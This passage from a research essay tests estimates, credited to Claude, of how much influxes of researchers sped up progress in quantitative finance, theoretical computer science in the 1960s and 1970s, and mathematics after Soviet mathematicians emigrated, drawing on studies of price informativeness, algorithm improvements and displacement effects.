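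Computing power grew even faster, increasing roughly a thousandfold over twenty years as chip density doubled every two years. The markets that the quants studied and traded in also expanded. Average daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 45 million shares in 1980 to about a billion in 2000, and Bai and colleagues describe steep falls in the costs of trading and of processing information. Deregulation was another input, because it let the newcomers build and sell what they designed. Labour grew perhaps fivefold while several other inputs grew twentyfold or more, which is nearly the reverse of the situation Davidson wanted to understand.

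Finance had the surplus of data that he suspected for short-range prediction, but not for long-range prediction. A trader predicting a price one second ahead gets millions of cases from a single year. But thirty years of history contain only six non-overlapping periods for an investor trying to predict which companies will do well over the next five years. More people or faster computers cannot add to that history, so an important input to long-range prediction stayed scarce.

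### How well the option formula fitted

Claude estimated that progress in options pricing sped up 5 to 10 times. An obvious measure of progress is how closely the 1973 formula matches market prices. To test this, one takes several options on the same share that expire on the same day, and calculates the volatility the formula would need to reproduce each price. The share has only one volatility, so the results should all agree if the formula is right.

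In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced how well the Black-Scholes formula matched option prices over three decades. Prices in Chicago differed widely from the formula at first, but moved towards it and were close by the mid-1980s. The fit worsened after the stock-market crash of October 1987 and stayed worse, because traders began to pay more than the formula's price for options that protect against another crash.

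On this measure, the formula did best before most of the scientists arrived, and its fit worsened while they were arriving. This doesn't show that they set the field back, because the measure is poor. MacKenzie's main argument is that the formula helped to create the prices it described. Black sold sheets of calculated values, traders carried them onto the exchange floor, and prices moved towards those values. The formula fit well in the mid-1980s partly because people were using it, and the crash led them to stop trusting one of its assumptions. The quants later built models in which volatility varies. These match prices far better, but a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any set of prices. A fairer test would compare how much money sellers lose when they use each generation of models to offset their risks.

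### How well share prices predict earnings

If a market employs more and better analysts, share prices should better distinguish good companies from bad ones. Bai and colleagues tested this on the large American companies in the S&P 500, using data from 1960 to 2014. For each year, they estimated how well a company's market value relative to its assets predicted its earnings one, three and five years later, after allowing for its current earnings and industry. Their measure, "price informativeness", is the standard deviation of the earnings predicted from prices. If companies valued one standard deviation above the average go on to earn $3 more than the average company for every $100 of assets, informativeness is 3. It would be 0 if prices were random.

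Between 1960 and 2010, informativeness rose by 60 per cent for earnings three years ahead and by 80 per cent for earnings five years ahead. It rose only modestly for earnings one year ahead, perhaps because current earnings already predict next year's quite well. Bai and colleagues found that informativeness was higher, and had risen more, among companies in which professional investors held a large share. Those investors' share of the average company rose from 20 per cent in 1980 to 60 per cent in 2014. Informativeness also rose more among fast-growing companies, where insiders have less of an advantage over the market. This is reasonable evidence that outside analysis improved and that prices did not become better predictors merely because companies disclosed more, although professionals may choose to invest in companies that are becoming easier to judge.

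Informativeness grew steadily over the whole fifty years, by about 0.9 per cent a year at the three-year horizon and 1.2 per cent at the five-year horizon. It did not grow noticeably faster after 1980. As in the chip industry, the lack of a speed-up could mean either that the newcomers achieved little or that progress would have slowed without them.

The result also depends on judgement calls. In a December 2013 draft, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013) reported that the information in stock and bond prices had not improved since 1960. Four months later, Bai, Philippon and Savov (2014) used a new model-based measure and found the improvement at horizons of three to five years. In the published paper, they add that informativeness seems to have fallen among companies outside the S&P 500. Their explanation is that this group came to include many more young, volatile companies, which makes comparisons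 over time misleading.

Farboodi, Matray, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2022) examined this difference further in *Where Has All the Data Gone?* They found that prices came to reflect more information about large, growing companies, but not about other companies. They argue that analysts focus on the companies where information is worth most, which are increasingly the largest. If so, the rise within the S&P 500 overstates the progress of the market as a whole, because part of it reflects a change in which companies analysts studied.

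### Patterns that fade, and patterns that were never there

Many quantitative researchers look for characteristics that predict which shares will do better than others. For example, shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for some months. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff rebuilt 97 such predictors from 80 academic studies. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares ranked highest and betting against the fifth ranked lowest. They compared returns during the period the original study had examined, between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

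The average return was 0.58 per cent a month in the original period. It was 26 per cent lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication, at about 0.25 per cent a month. The first fall sets an upper limit on how much of the original result came from luck or selective reporting, because investors who had already seen the unpublished paper would also have reduced the return. The remaining 32 percentage points are an estimate of the effect of investors reading the study and trading on it. Returns fell less where trading was costly or risky, and bets against the low-ranked shares increased after publication, as one would expect if readers were acting on the research.

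The estimates changed as the study grew. In a draft covering 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff (2013) found falls of about 10 and 35 per cent. The difference between the two falls, which measures the effect of publication, changed less, from 25 to 32 percentage points. The study shows that the market absorbs research, and perhaps that research makes prices more accurate. It does not show that absorption got faster as the scientists arrived, which would require comparing how quickly patterns published in, say, 1975 and 1995 faded.

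More researchers also produce more false discoveries, because they are all searching the same history of prices. Suppose they test 1,000 patterns, of which 50 are real, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real pattern. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, they will find 40 real patterns and, by chance, about 48 false ones. If ten times as many researchers test 10,000 patterns, but the market still contains the same 50 real ones, they will find the same 40 and about 498 false ones. Published discoveries rise sixfold, from 88 to 538, but include no new real patterns.

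Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that something like this had happened. They collected 316 published predictors and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics were probably false. They proposed requiring a t-statistic (the size of the effect divided by its standard error) of at least 3 for a new predictor, rather than the usual 2. In the example with 10,000 patterns, that rule would cut the false discoveries from 498 to about 27, but also the real ones from 40 to about 21.

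Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) disagreed in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* They rebuilt 153 predictors, tested them in 93 countries, and found that more than four fifths held up. The disagreement is mainly about whether the predictors are separate guesses, as Harvey and colleagues assume. If they are, each new attempt raises the chance of a lucky result. Jensen and colleagues showed that the predictors fall into 13 groups of closely related ones, and used a statistical model in which evidence for one member of a group counts partly as evidence for the others. On that view, many related predictors make the basic effects more credible.

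McLean and Pontiff's results favour the second view, at least for well-known predictors. If more than half of their predictors had been pure luck, the average return should have dropped by about half as soon as the original period ended, but it dropped by 26 per cent. Their predictors could still be clustered rather than independent, even though the average correlation between pairs is only 0.033. If 97 predictors formed 13 groups of seven or eight, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, the average over all pairs would also be about 0.03.

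The defence still implies that counting discoveries overstates progress. If 153 predictors express 13 ideas, researchers have published each idea about twelve times on average. Harvey and colleagues would attribute the overstatement to luck rather than duplication.

### Competition for a fixed prize

In some kinds of trading, whoever is first gets the whole reward, and being first creates almost nothing of value to anyone else. In most sciences, by contrast, two people who make the same discovery a day apart waste some effort, but the discovery is still useful to others. Budish and colleagues studied a clear example in trading. Investors can bet on the S&P 500 index through a futures contract that trades in Chicago (ES) or a fund whose shares trade in New York (SPY). Because both follow the same index, their prices move together over minutes, but not over a millisecond. When ES rises first,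 a fast trader can buy SPY at the old price, sell ES at the new one, and keep the difference at almost no risk.

According to a research summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, the median arbitrage opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. On that measure, traders became about 14 times faster. The profit from each opportunity stayed the same. In his slides, Budish (2016) called the arbitrage a "constant" of the market, which competition does not remove. A price gap opens whenever one market moves before the other, and greater speed only changes who profits from it.

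Suppose the opportunities are worth $100 million a year in total, and a firm that can compete for them costs $5 million a year to run. If N equally good firms compete, each wins $100 million/N on average. New firms keep entering until that equals their costs, which happens at N = 20, when the industry as a whole is spending $100 million a year to win $100 million. If the cost of running a firm falls by half, 40 firms will compete for the same $100 million. Each firm's researchers still pay for themselves, but doubling the labour has not increased the total value of the opportunities.

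As a remedy, Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them all at once in an auction, for example every tenth of a second. A trader one millisecond faster than her rivals would then benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond before the auction, which would happen one time in a hundred. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete on price.

Not all of quantitative finance is such a race. When investors trade on a published pattern, the return shrinks, so competition reduces the mispricing. The 58 per cent fall that McLean and Pontiff measured is a loss to investors who use the pattern, but some of it reflects more accurate prices. Even there, one trader's profit is often another's loss, and a fund that hires better physicists can grow by taking profits from its rivals, much as an arriving mathematician can take a post that somebody else would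 have held. Philippon and Reshef mention evidence that leading managers had been moving from mutual funds to hedge funds since the early 1990s. A firm's profits, or the salaries it offers to physicists, are therefore a poor guide to how fast the field as a whole was advancing.

### What finance costs its customers

The finance industry's basic job is to move money from savers to borrowers and look after it on the way. The broadest measure of whether it got better at this is its unit cost, which is the industry's total income divided by the amount of assets it handles. If better models and faster computers made the work more efficient, and competition led firms to pass on the savings, the cost per dollar of assets should have fallen.

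Philippon (2011) studied 140 years of American finance and found that the unit cost of finance was higher than it had been a century earlier. He suggested that an increase in trading of uncertain social value had cancelled out the gains from information technology, as one would expect if much of the new labour went into races for fixed prizes. A later draft, *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, put the cost at around 2 per cent of assets a year and found that it had risen over the previous thirty years. The version published in 2015 gives a range of 1.5 to 2 per cent and is more cautious about the trend, but it shows no sign of the large fall that a threefold improvement would suggest.

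The measure is more useful for exposing exaggerated claims about finance as a whole than for judging the quants, because most of the cost comes from activities they hardly touched, such as branch banking and lending. The measure also counts high pay as inefficiency. If pay made up half of the industry's costs and was 50 per cent higher than the same skills earned elsewhere, removing that premium would lower the unit cost by a sixth without any change in how the work was done. The unit cost could therefore stay flat despite fast progress in a few specialised areas, provided that the benefits went to the specialists.

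### Could the pace have tripled?

The price studies don't rule out Claude's lower figure, a threefold speed-up. Informativeness grew at a steady 0.9 to 1.2 per cent a year, so a threefold speed-up implies that growth would have slowed to between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent without the influx, which nobody has shown. If the spending-based labour factor of about 5 is roughly right, a threefold speed-up also implies an elasticity of 0.68, with none of the gain coming from the thousandfold growth in computing power. The upper figure, a fivefold speed-up, implies an elasticity of 1, which is very hard to believe because it means no effort was wasted on duplicated predictors or races for milliseconds. For long-range prediction, where data were scarce, a speed-up of between 1 and 2 times seems more likely than one of between 3 and 5.

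The shrinking arbitrage windows would support a much larger factor, but they date from 2005 to 2011, after the period Claude described, and much of the shrinkage came from better equipment. In 2010, Spread Networks completed a cable of around $300 million between Chicago and New York that cut a signal's round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. The flat unit cost contradicts any claim that the influx made finance as a whole several times more productive. The record of the option formula neither supports nor contradicts Claude's separate figure for options.

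Such questions are especially hard to settle in finance. As Philippon and Reshef point out, financial firms seldom report research spending and until recently could not patent their ideas, and a fund that finds a profitable pattern has good reason to keep it secret. Davidson proposes listing the achievements of each period and asking experts about them, which could at least start with Silber's review. It lists 38 innovations in the thirteen years to 1982, or about three a year. For Claude's estimate to hold, the following decades would need to have produced roughly 9 to 15 a year of similar importance.

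## The growth of theoretical computer science in the 1960s and 1970s

Theoretical computer science studies which problems a computer can solve and how many steps it needs to solve them. Alan Turing partly answered the first question in 1936 by proving that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Research on the number of steps grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, while American universities were opening their first computer science departments. Claude estimated that this growth made theory and algorithms advance 5 to 8 times faster. This estimate is easier to examine than the one about finance, because theorists publish their results and can say how many steps each result saves.

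Sorting n names by comparing every name with every other takes about n²/2 comparisons, or 500 billion for a million names. Mergesort, which repeatedly splits the list in half and then merges the sorted pieces, takes about n × log₂ n, or 20 million. Theorists drop constant factors and write these counts as O(n²) and O(n log n), because the difference in growth outweighs any constant once n is large enough.

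Researchers also look for lower bounds, which are proofs that any algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives the argument for sorting. A list of n names has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain possible. Any method that works by comparing names therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log n. Mergesort already achieves this growth rate, so further research cannot produce a comparison method whose number of steps grows more slowly.

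### How many people came

Purdue University opened the first American computer science department in October 1962. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966, 107 in 1970 and 244 in 1976, a thirteenfold rise in ten years, according to the National Science Foundation's *Computer sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*. *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science*, a survey of 1975–76, covered 60 departments that trained doctoral students. By 1992 there were over 150 such departments, according to the National Academies' *Computing the Future*.

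Theorists also gained two annual conferences. Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS) began in 1960 as a meeting on switching circuits and took its current name in 1975. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) began in 1969. Each accepted only a few dozen papers a year in the 1970s, so their programmes show that the field had become established but not how fast it was growing.

The doctorate figures are uncertain. For 1985, the National Academies list four totals between 248 and 326, the highest of which comes from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of departments that includes Canada. All four totals also cover the whole of computer science, not just theory. The survey of 1975–76 broke degrees down by specialty, but measuring the growth of theory would require the same breakdown for every year from the early 1960s.

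New doctorates are also a poor guide to the number of people doing research, since most of the early researchers had trained in something else. *Production and Utilization of Computer Manpower in U. S. Higher Education*, which covers the years up to 1969–70, found that half the teachers in departments with degree programmes had doctorates, and that only half of those doctorates were in computer science. These shares allow a rough estimate of how much labour grew during the 1970s. Universities awarded 264 computer science doctorates between 1966 and 1970, and the total since 1966 had reached 2,250 by 1980. Counting only these people gives an 8.5-fold rise in labour. Adding an equal number of researchers in 1970 with doctorates from other fields, and assuming that they all stayed and nobody like them joined, reduces the factor to 4.8. Also adding the teachers without doctorates, on the same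 assumption, reduces it to 2.9. All three figures assume that people with doctorates went on doing research, and that theory kept a constant share of them.

Teaching took up some of the new labour, and professors with more students presumably proved fewer theorems. Between 1976 and 1982, the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science rose 3.6-fold, from 5,664 to 20,431, while the number of new doctorates fell slightly, from 244 to 220. *Computer Sciences at Purdue University 1962 to 2000* (Rice and Rosen, 2002) attributes two periods of crisis in the department to national surges in undergraduate enrolment.

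### Counting faster algorithms

The best measure of the field's progress comes from Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They chose 11 areas of computing by comparing the courses at 20 leading universities, then took one textbook from each area for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. The 57 books gave them 113 "algorithm families", each containing all the algorithms that solve one problem exactly. They then searched more than 1,100 research papers for faster algorithms. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input, so they ignored smaller constant factors, savings in memory, and methods that spread the work over several processors.

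One of Sherry and Thompson's examples is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of a list of positive and negative numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with an O(n³) method and soon found an O(n²) one. Michael Shamos reduced that to O(n log n), and in 1982 Jay Kadane reached O(n). For a list of a million numbers, the number of steps fell by a factor of about a trillion in five years. Progress then ended, because any algorithm has to read the whole list. Later in 1982, David Gries published another O(n) algorithm, which Sherry and Thompson leave out because it was no faster than Kadane's.

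The families contain eight algorithms each on average, or about 900 in total, but only 276 were the first in their family or an improvement. Duplication therefore wasted at most the other 70 per cent. The real loss was smaller, since an algorithm that isn't faster in the worst case may still be simpler, or faster on typical inputs.

Progress on this measure peaked in the 1970s, when researchers found 23 new families and improved 34 per cent of those already known. Both rates fell afterwards. Using the same data, Liu puts the share of known families improved at 33 per cent in the 1970s and 7 per cent in the 2010s. The figures depend somewhat on how one groups the algorithms. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, counts 128 families, 25 of them new in the 1970s, and finds improvements in 30 per cent of the older ones.

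If one simply compares these rates with the number of doctorates, the labour elasticity comes out negative. Universities awarded about 188 doctorates a year in the 1970s and 1,452 in 2006. Taking the second figure as a guide to the 2010s, labour rose 7.7-fold while the share of families improved fell from 33 to 7 per cent:

log(7/33) / log(7.7) ≈ −0.76

By the 2010s, many problems had no better algorithm left to find, so the fall in pace does not by itself show that adding researchers slowed the field down. Liu collected the best lower bound for each of the 113 families and found that 64 per cent already had an optimal algorithm. That figure includes problems whose known exact algorithms all take exponential time, on the widely held but unproven assumption that no fast algorithm exists. If only the other 36 per cent could still improve, at most about 19 per cent of them did so in the 2010s.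 Some families had no room left in the 1970s either, so among those that could still improve, the pace fell perhaps two- or threefold, rather than nearly fivefold.

Researchers also moved to questions that the measure leaves out. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms that accept a small error in return for speed. Finding the shortest round trip through 85,900 places once took the equivalent of 136 years on a single processor, while an approximate method can find a route through 100,000 places in minutes, guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In each decade since the 1970s, approximation has brought improvements to 8 to 12 per cent of the 118 problems they examined. Work on exact algorithms for a single processor peaked in the 1970s and work on parallel algorithms in the 1980s, but work on approximation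 is still growing.

### Proofs that nothing faster exists

According to Liu, researchers proved better lower bounds for 5 per cent of the families in the 1960s, when the influx began, and 23 per cent in the 1970s, when it was well under way. This 4.6-fold rise is near the lower end of Claude's range, and is the closest we can get to a labour elasticity from the records.

The elasticity estimates below assume that labour grew as much from the 1960s to the 1970s as it did between 1970 and 1980, that theory's share of it stayed constant, that all lower bounds are equally valuable, and that the newcomers caused the whole increase. If labour grew 4.8-fold, the elasticity is log 4.6 / log 4.8, or 0.97. The other two labour growth factors, 8.5 and 2.9, give elasticities of 0.71 and 1.43.

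The last assumption is the weakest. In Liu's list, 27 families have lower bounds dating from the 1970s, and ten of those came from two papers. Richard Karp's 1972 paper covered five, including the round-trip problem. It used a new technique of showing that a problem is at least as hard as a whole class of others, so that a fast solution to one would give a fast solution to all. Karp had received his doctorate in applied mathematics in 1959, three years before Purdue opened its computer science department. The other paper, published in 1975 by Shamos and Dan Hoey of Yale's young computer science department, covered five problems about the geometry of points. The newcomers clearly contributed, but part of the jump came from a powerful idea by someone already in the field.

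Researchers could look up who made each of the 163 improvements that Sherry and Thompson counted after the first algorithm in each family. If most came from people who had entered the field through the new departments, the case for a large effect would be stronger, though not conclusive, since a mathematician elsewhere might have found some of the same algorithms a year or two later.

### Multiplying matrices

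A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The ordinary method for two N × N matrices multiplies every row by every column, which takes N³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that two 2 × 2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight, if one first adds and subtracts the right entries. The same method works on larger matrices if each is divided into four blocks, and each block is divided again in the same way. When N is 1,024, the matrices can be divided ten times, so the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰ to 7¹⁰, or from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

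For large N, Strassen's method takes about N^2.807 steps to multiply two N×N matrices, since log₂ 7 is about 2.807. Theorists have been lowering that exponent since. It cannot go below 2, because an algorithm has to read all N² entries of each matrix.

| Year | Exponent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| before 1969 | 3 | |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 0.193 |
| 1978 | 2.795 | 0.012 |
| 1979 | 2.780 | 0.015 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.258 |
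| 1982 | 2.496 | 0.026 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 0.017 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.103 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 0.0018 |
| 2012 | 2.37287 | 0.0008 |
| 2020 | 2.37286 | 0.00001 |
| 2022 | 2.37187 | 0.0010 |
| 2023 | 2.37155 | 0.0003 |
| 2024 | 2.37134 | 0.0002 |

Between 1969 and 1990, after Strassen's first step, the exponent for matrix multiplication fell by about 0.02 a year. Between 1990 and 2024 it fell by about 0.00012 a year, about 170 times more slowly, although far more people were working in computer science. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, the earlier reductions cut the number of steps by a factor of 53, and the later ones cut it by a further 4 per cent.

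The early progress doesn't follow the supply of researchers closely either. Nobody improved on Strassen's discovery for nine years, while the number of new doctorates tripled. The largest reduction came in 1981, from Arnold Schönhage, a German mathematician. Strassen was working in Zurich, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, who set the record of 1990, were at IBM. A count of doctorates from American universities therefore misses much of the labour behind this series.

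Unlike sorting, matrix multiplication has not reached a known optimum. Liu lists only the trivial lower bound, so the true exponent could be anywhere from 2 to the current record. Progress has slowed partly because the records since 1990 all build on Coppersmith and Winograd's construction. In 2018, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved that the known ways of using this construction cannot bring the exponent down to 2. Further large gains may need a different approach, and more people refining the old one would do little to produce it.

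### Computers as an input

Davidson doubted that this case was useful because computers improved while the departments grew. Computers did improve, and the staff needed to run university computer facilities rose from 14,000 to 26,000 in the three years to 1969–70, according to *Production and Utilization of Computer Manpower in U. S. Higher Education*. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests how faster computers could speed up theory. There may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but most are hard to explore until computers are fast enough.

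That explanation works for algorithms whose designers judge them by running them on real problems, but it fits Sherry and Thompson's measure poorly. They count an algorithm once somebody has shown how its number of steps grows in the worst case, which takes only pencil and paper. They know of no working implementation of Coppersmith and Winograd's algorithm or its successors, because large hidden constants make these methods impractical. Faster computers can therefore hardly have helped anyone test them.

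Even where better computers didn't help theorists prove anything, they made theory more valuable by making larger problems practical. Algorithms whose running time grows more slowly with problem size save more on larger problems, so theorists had more reason to look for them. The median algorithm family improved by 6 per cent a year for problems of size 1,000 and by 28 per cent a year for problems of size one billion.

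Davidson's other remark, that proofs about algorithms may need only cognitive labour, is therefore largely right for this measure. This makes theory a cleaner case than finance for estimating λ, the exponent that governs duplication loss, because a rise in compute cannot explain much of the progress. It also makes theory less like AI research, because theory has a weight α of 1 in the CES formula and so no second input that could run short. The labour elasticity of theory can at most suggest an upper limit on the elasticity of a field that depends on experiments, if the two fields are otherwise alike.

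### A new subject or more people

Universities opened departments because computing was becoming important and there was suddenly much to discover. Rice and Rosen write in *History of the Department* that the work at Purdue in the 1960s was to define courses, degree programmes and "indirectly the field itself". The influx of researchers therefore coincided with the easiest discoveries, and either could explain a high rate of discovery in the 1970s.

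A young field can show the same pattern without any influx. Suppose a field starts with 160 possible improvements, and a constant number of researchers finds 4 per cent of the remaining ones each year. They would find about 54 in the first decade and about 10 in the fifth. This fivefold fall is about the same as the fall in the share of families improved between the 1970s and the 2010s. Adding researchers at the start would bring more of the discoveries forward, but a historian couldn't tell how many from the dates alone.

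After levelling off in the late 1970s, doctorates grew in a second wave, from 220 in 1982 to 997 in 1995, when the field was already well established. Liu reports that the share of families improved nevertheless kept falling from its high point in the 1970s. If labour had been the main cause of that earlier peak, we would expect the second wave to have brought another. This is fairly strong evidence that how new the field was mattered more than how many people worked in it, at least for problems in the textbooks.

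The comparison has two weaknesses. Many people in the second wave worked on parallel algorithms, approximation or subjects far from theory, and the decline might have been steeper without them. Textbooks also tend to cover problems that earlier generations had already studied thoroughly, so the newcomers of the 1990s were less likely to produce an improvement that Sherry and Thompson would count.

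Researchers could also waste effort trying to speed up a method without knowing that it was already about as fast as possible. An O(n²) method for comparing two sequences, such as strands of DNA, was available by 1968. In 2015, two teams independently showed that no substantially faster method exists, provided an unproven assumption holds. Anyone who looked for one in the intervening 47 years was therefore probably attempting the impossible. In the research equation this looks like steeply diminishing returns, but the limit came from the problem itself, so more of any other input would not have helped.

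### The estimate of 5 to 8 times

Claude's range requires a large increase in labour. With λ at 0.75, a fivefold speed-up requires about 8.5 times the labour and an eightfold one requires 16 times. On the estimates above, labour grew between 2.9- and 8.5-fold during the 1970s, which would give a speed-up of 2.2 to 5. Labour may well have grown more over the full twenty years that Claude described, because there were no computer science departments in 1960. But many mathematicians and engineers were already studying computation, and nobody counted them.

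The improvement rates give less support to a speed-up of 5 to 8 times. If the field would have continued at its earlier pace without the influx, a speed-up that large would mean that only 4 to 7 per cent of algorithm families were improved per decade before it, compared with 34 per cent in the 1970s. So low a rate is unlikely, because Liu describes the work of improving algorithms as well under way by the 1960s.

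Lower bounds did increase nearly fivefold, so someone who looked only at them could reach Claude's lower figure, but Karp's technique accounts for part of that increase. An estimate of 2 to 5 times seems more reasonable for the effect of the added people on theory in the 1970s, though it depends on an assumed value of λ. Claude's separate estimate of 3 to 4 times for the whole of computer science is even harder to assess, because most of the field did need computers, which were improving over the same period.

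## Soviet mathematicians after 1991, and chemists who fled Nazi Germany

More than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union around the time it collapsed, and dozens of chemists reached the United States after the Nazis came to power. Unlike the people who went into finance and computer science, both groups moved for reasons unrelated to the state of their subjects, which makes each influx what economists call a natural experiment. The Soviet mathematicians seem largely to have displaced Americans, but American inventors patented considerably more in the fields that the refugee chemists entered.

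### Two separate mathematical communities

For most of the Soviet period, the authorities opened mathematicians' letters from abroad and required special permission to publish in foreign journals. In 1936, a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals. He survived, but his colleagues began to publish almost entirely in Russian. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. Borjas and Doran report in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that Americans published about three times as many papers as the Soviets before the collapse. But for every American paper, the Soviets published 1.4 in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

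Hardly anyone in either country expected the Soviet system to fall, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind, and Soviet mathematicians had not chosen theirs to suit American employers. When the émigrés arrived, some Americans suddenly had many new rivals and potential collaborators in their subjects, while others in the same department had almost none. The less affected Americans can serve as a comparison group, which none of the earlier cases offered.

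Borjas and Doran combined the American Mathematical Society's publication records, which sort papers into 63 fields, with databases of citations and doctoral degrees. They found 29,392 American and 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who had been active before the collapse. Of the Soviets, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 equalled only 1.1 per cent of the number of Americans, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. Their share of American papers rose to about 12 per cent in the ten most Soviet fields and stayed below 4 per cent in the ten most American ones.

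### What happened to the Americans they competed with

Borjas and Doran measured each American's exposure by comparing the share of that person's papers in each field with the share of Soviet papers in the same field. One measure is the correlation coefficient between the two sets of shares, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Another, the index of similarity, adds up the overlap between the two shares in each field. If 50 per cent of Soviet papers and 40 per cent of an American's papers are in field A, and they have no other field in common, the index is 0.4.

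They then estimated an equation of this form:

papers in a year = personal level + year effect + experience effect + θ × overlap × (1 from 1992, 0 before)

The personal level accounts for differences in talent, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all mathematicians alike. θ (theta) then measures how much more the output of people with Soviet-like interests changed after 1991 than everyone else's. When overlap is measured by the correlation coefficient, θ is −0.133. An American whose interests matched the Soviets' perfectly would therefore have published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose interests were unrelated to theirs, or about 2.2 fewer over the 17 years to 2008, which is a third of the average American's output. The papers that mathematician published each year would also have received about 20 fewer citations.

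The loss of a third applies to a perfect match, so it isn't typical. Very few people were close to one, and among American thesis advisers the average correlation was 0.09. At that level, the same equation implies a loss of 0.2 papers over 17 years, or 3 per cent. The index of similarity implies larger losses, since a difference of only 0.1 means 2.6 fewer papers over the period. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

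The losses probably weren't caused by Soviet-style subjects going out of fashion or losing funding after the Cold War. When Borjas and Doran allowed each field to have its own ups and downs every year, the losses remained about as large.

Exposed mathematicians also produced fewer highly cited papers. Among the quarter whose interests correlated most with the Soviets', the number of papers in the most cited tenth fell by about a fifth after 1991. Among the least exposed quarter, it barely changed. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré did not see this decline, but they produced no more highly cited papers than before. These coauthors were not a random group, since émigrés presumably chose to work with people who were doing well.

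A perfect match with the research interests of Soviet mathematicians raised the chance that a mathematician would stop publishing at any given time by about 50 per cent, with the effect concentrated among those less than ten years into their careers. It also raised the chance of changing institution by 17 percentage points. Borjas and Doran estimate that those who left a department that hired an émigré tended to go to an institution that produced 91 per cent fewer papers. This is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because elite departments hired many of the émigrés, and most people who leave an elite department move to a less productive one. Among people who moved, the link between overlap and the quality of the new institution was not statistically significant.

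### The size of the pie

Losses to some Americans would not matter much for the pace of progress if the field as a whole gained. Borjas and Doran therefore estimated how many papers the established Americans would have published without the influx, and compared this with the number that the Americans and the émigrés actually published. For the 1990s, they projected each person's output from their career path before 1992. For the longer period, they used the equation above with the Soviet effect removed.

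| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by established Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés in the United States | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total (rounded separately) | 9,245 | 7,831 |
| Total compared with prediction | −236 | +284 |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the Americans' output fell and that the émigrés' output roughly filled the gap. They find no evidence that total output grew much. Neither difference in the bottom row is statistically significant.

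The evidence for complete displacement is stronger for the 1990s than for the longer period to 2008. In the 1990s, Americans published 607 fewer papers a year than predicted, a shortfall more than three times the standard error of about 190. Over the longer period, the shortfall was only 149, which could easily be chance, so the data are compatible with both full displacement and almost none.

The predictions are not very accurate either. The least exposed quarter of Americans should have been the easiest to predict, since the influx hardly affected them, yet they published 39 per cent more in the 1990s than predicted from their earlier careers. With an error that large for one group, we cannot use this method to detect a change of 2 or 3 per cent in the total.

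These uncertainties make it almost impossible to estimate a labour elasticity. If the émigrés' papers are a fair measure of the labour they added, labour rose by 3.9 per cent in the 1990s while output was 2.5 per cent below the prediction, which gives an elasticity of log 0.975 / log 1.039, or about −0.7. For the longer period, labour rose by 5.7 per cent and output by 3.8 per cent, which gives about +0.7. Although the influx was well identified, it was too small for its effect on total output to stand out.

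### Posts, pages and attention

Borjas and Doran attribute this result to how little room American mathematics had to expand. Departments that trained doctoral students had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95. In the 82 leading departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal money for university research in mathematics declined slightly in real terms over the decade. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations to help pay for Soviet mathematicians, and all refused.

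People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of new faculty in the 1991–92 hiring survey. Unemployment among new American doctorates in mathematics reached 12 per cent in 1991, and the society reported that recent immigrants were a leading cause. Journal space and readers' attention may have been further limits. A journal that prints a fixed number of pages must reject one paper to accept another, and leading researchers can absorb only so many new results a year.

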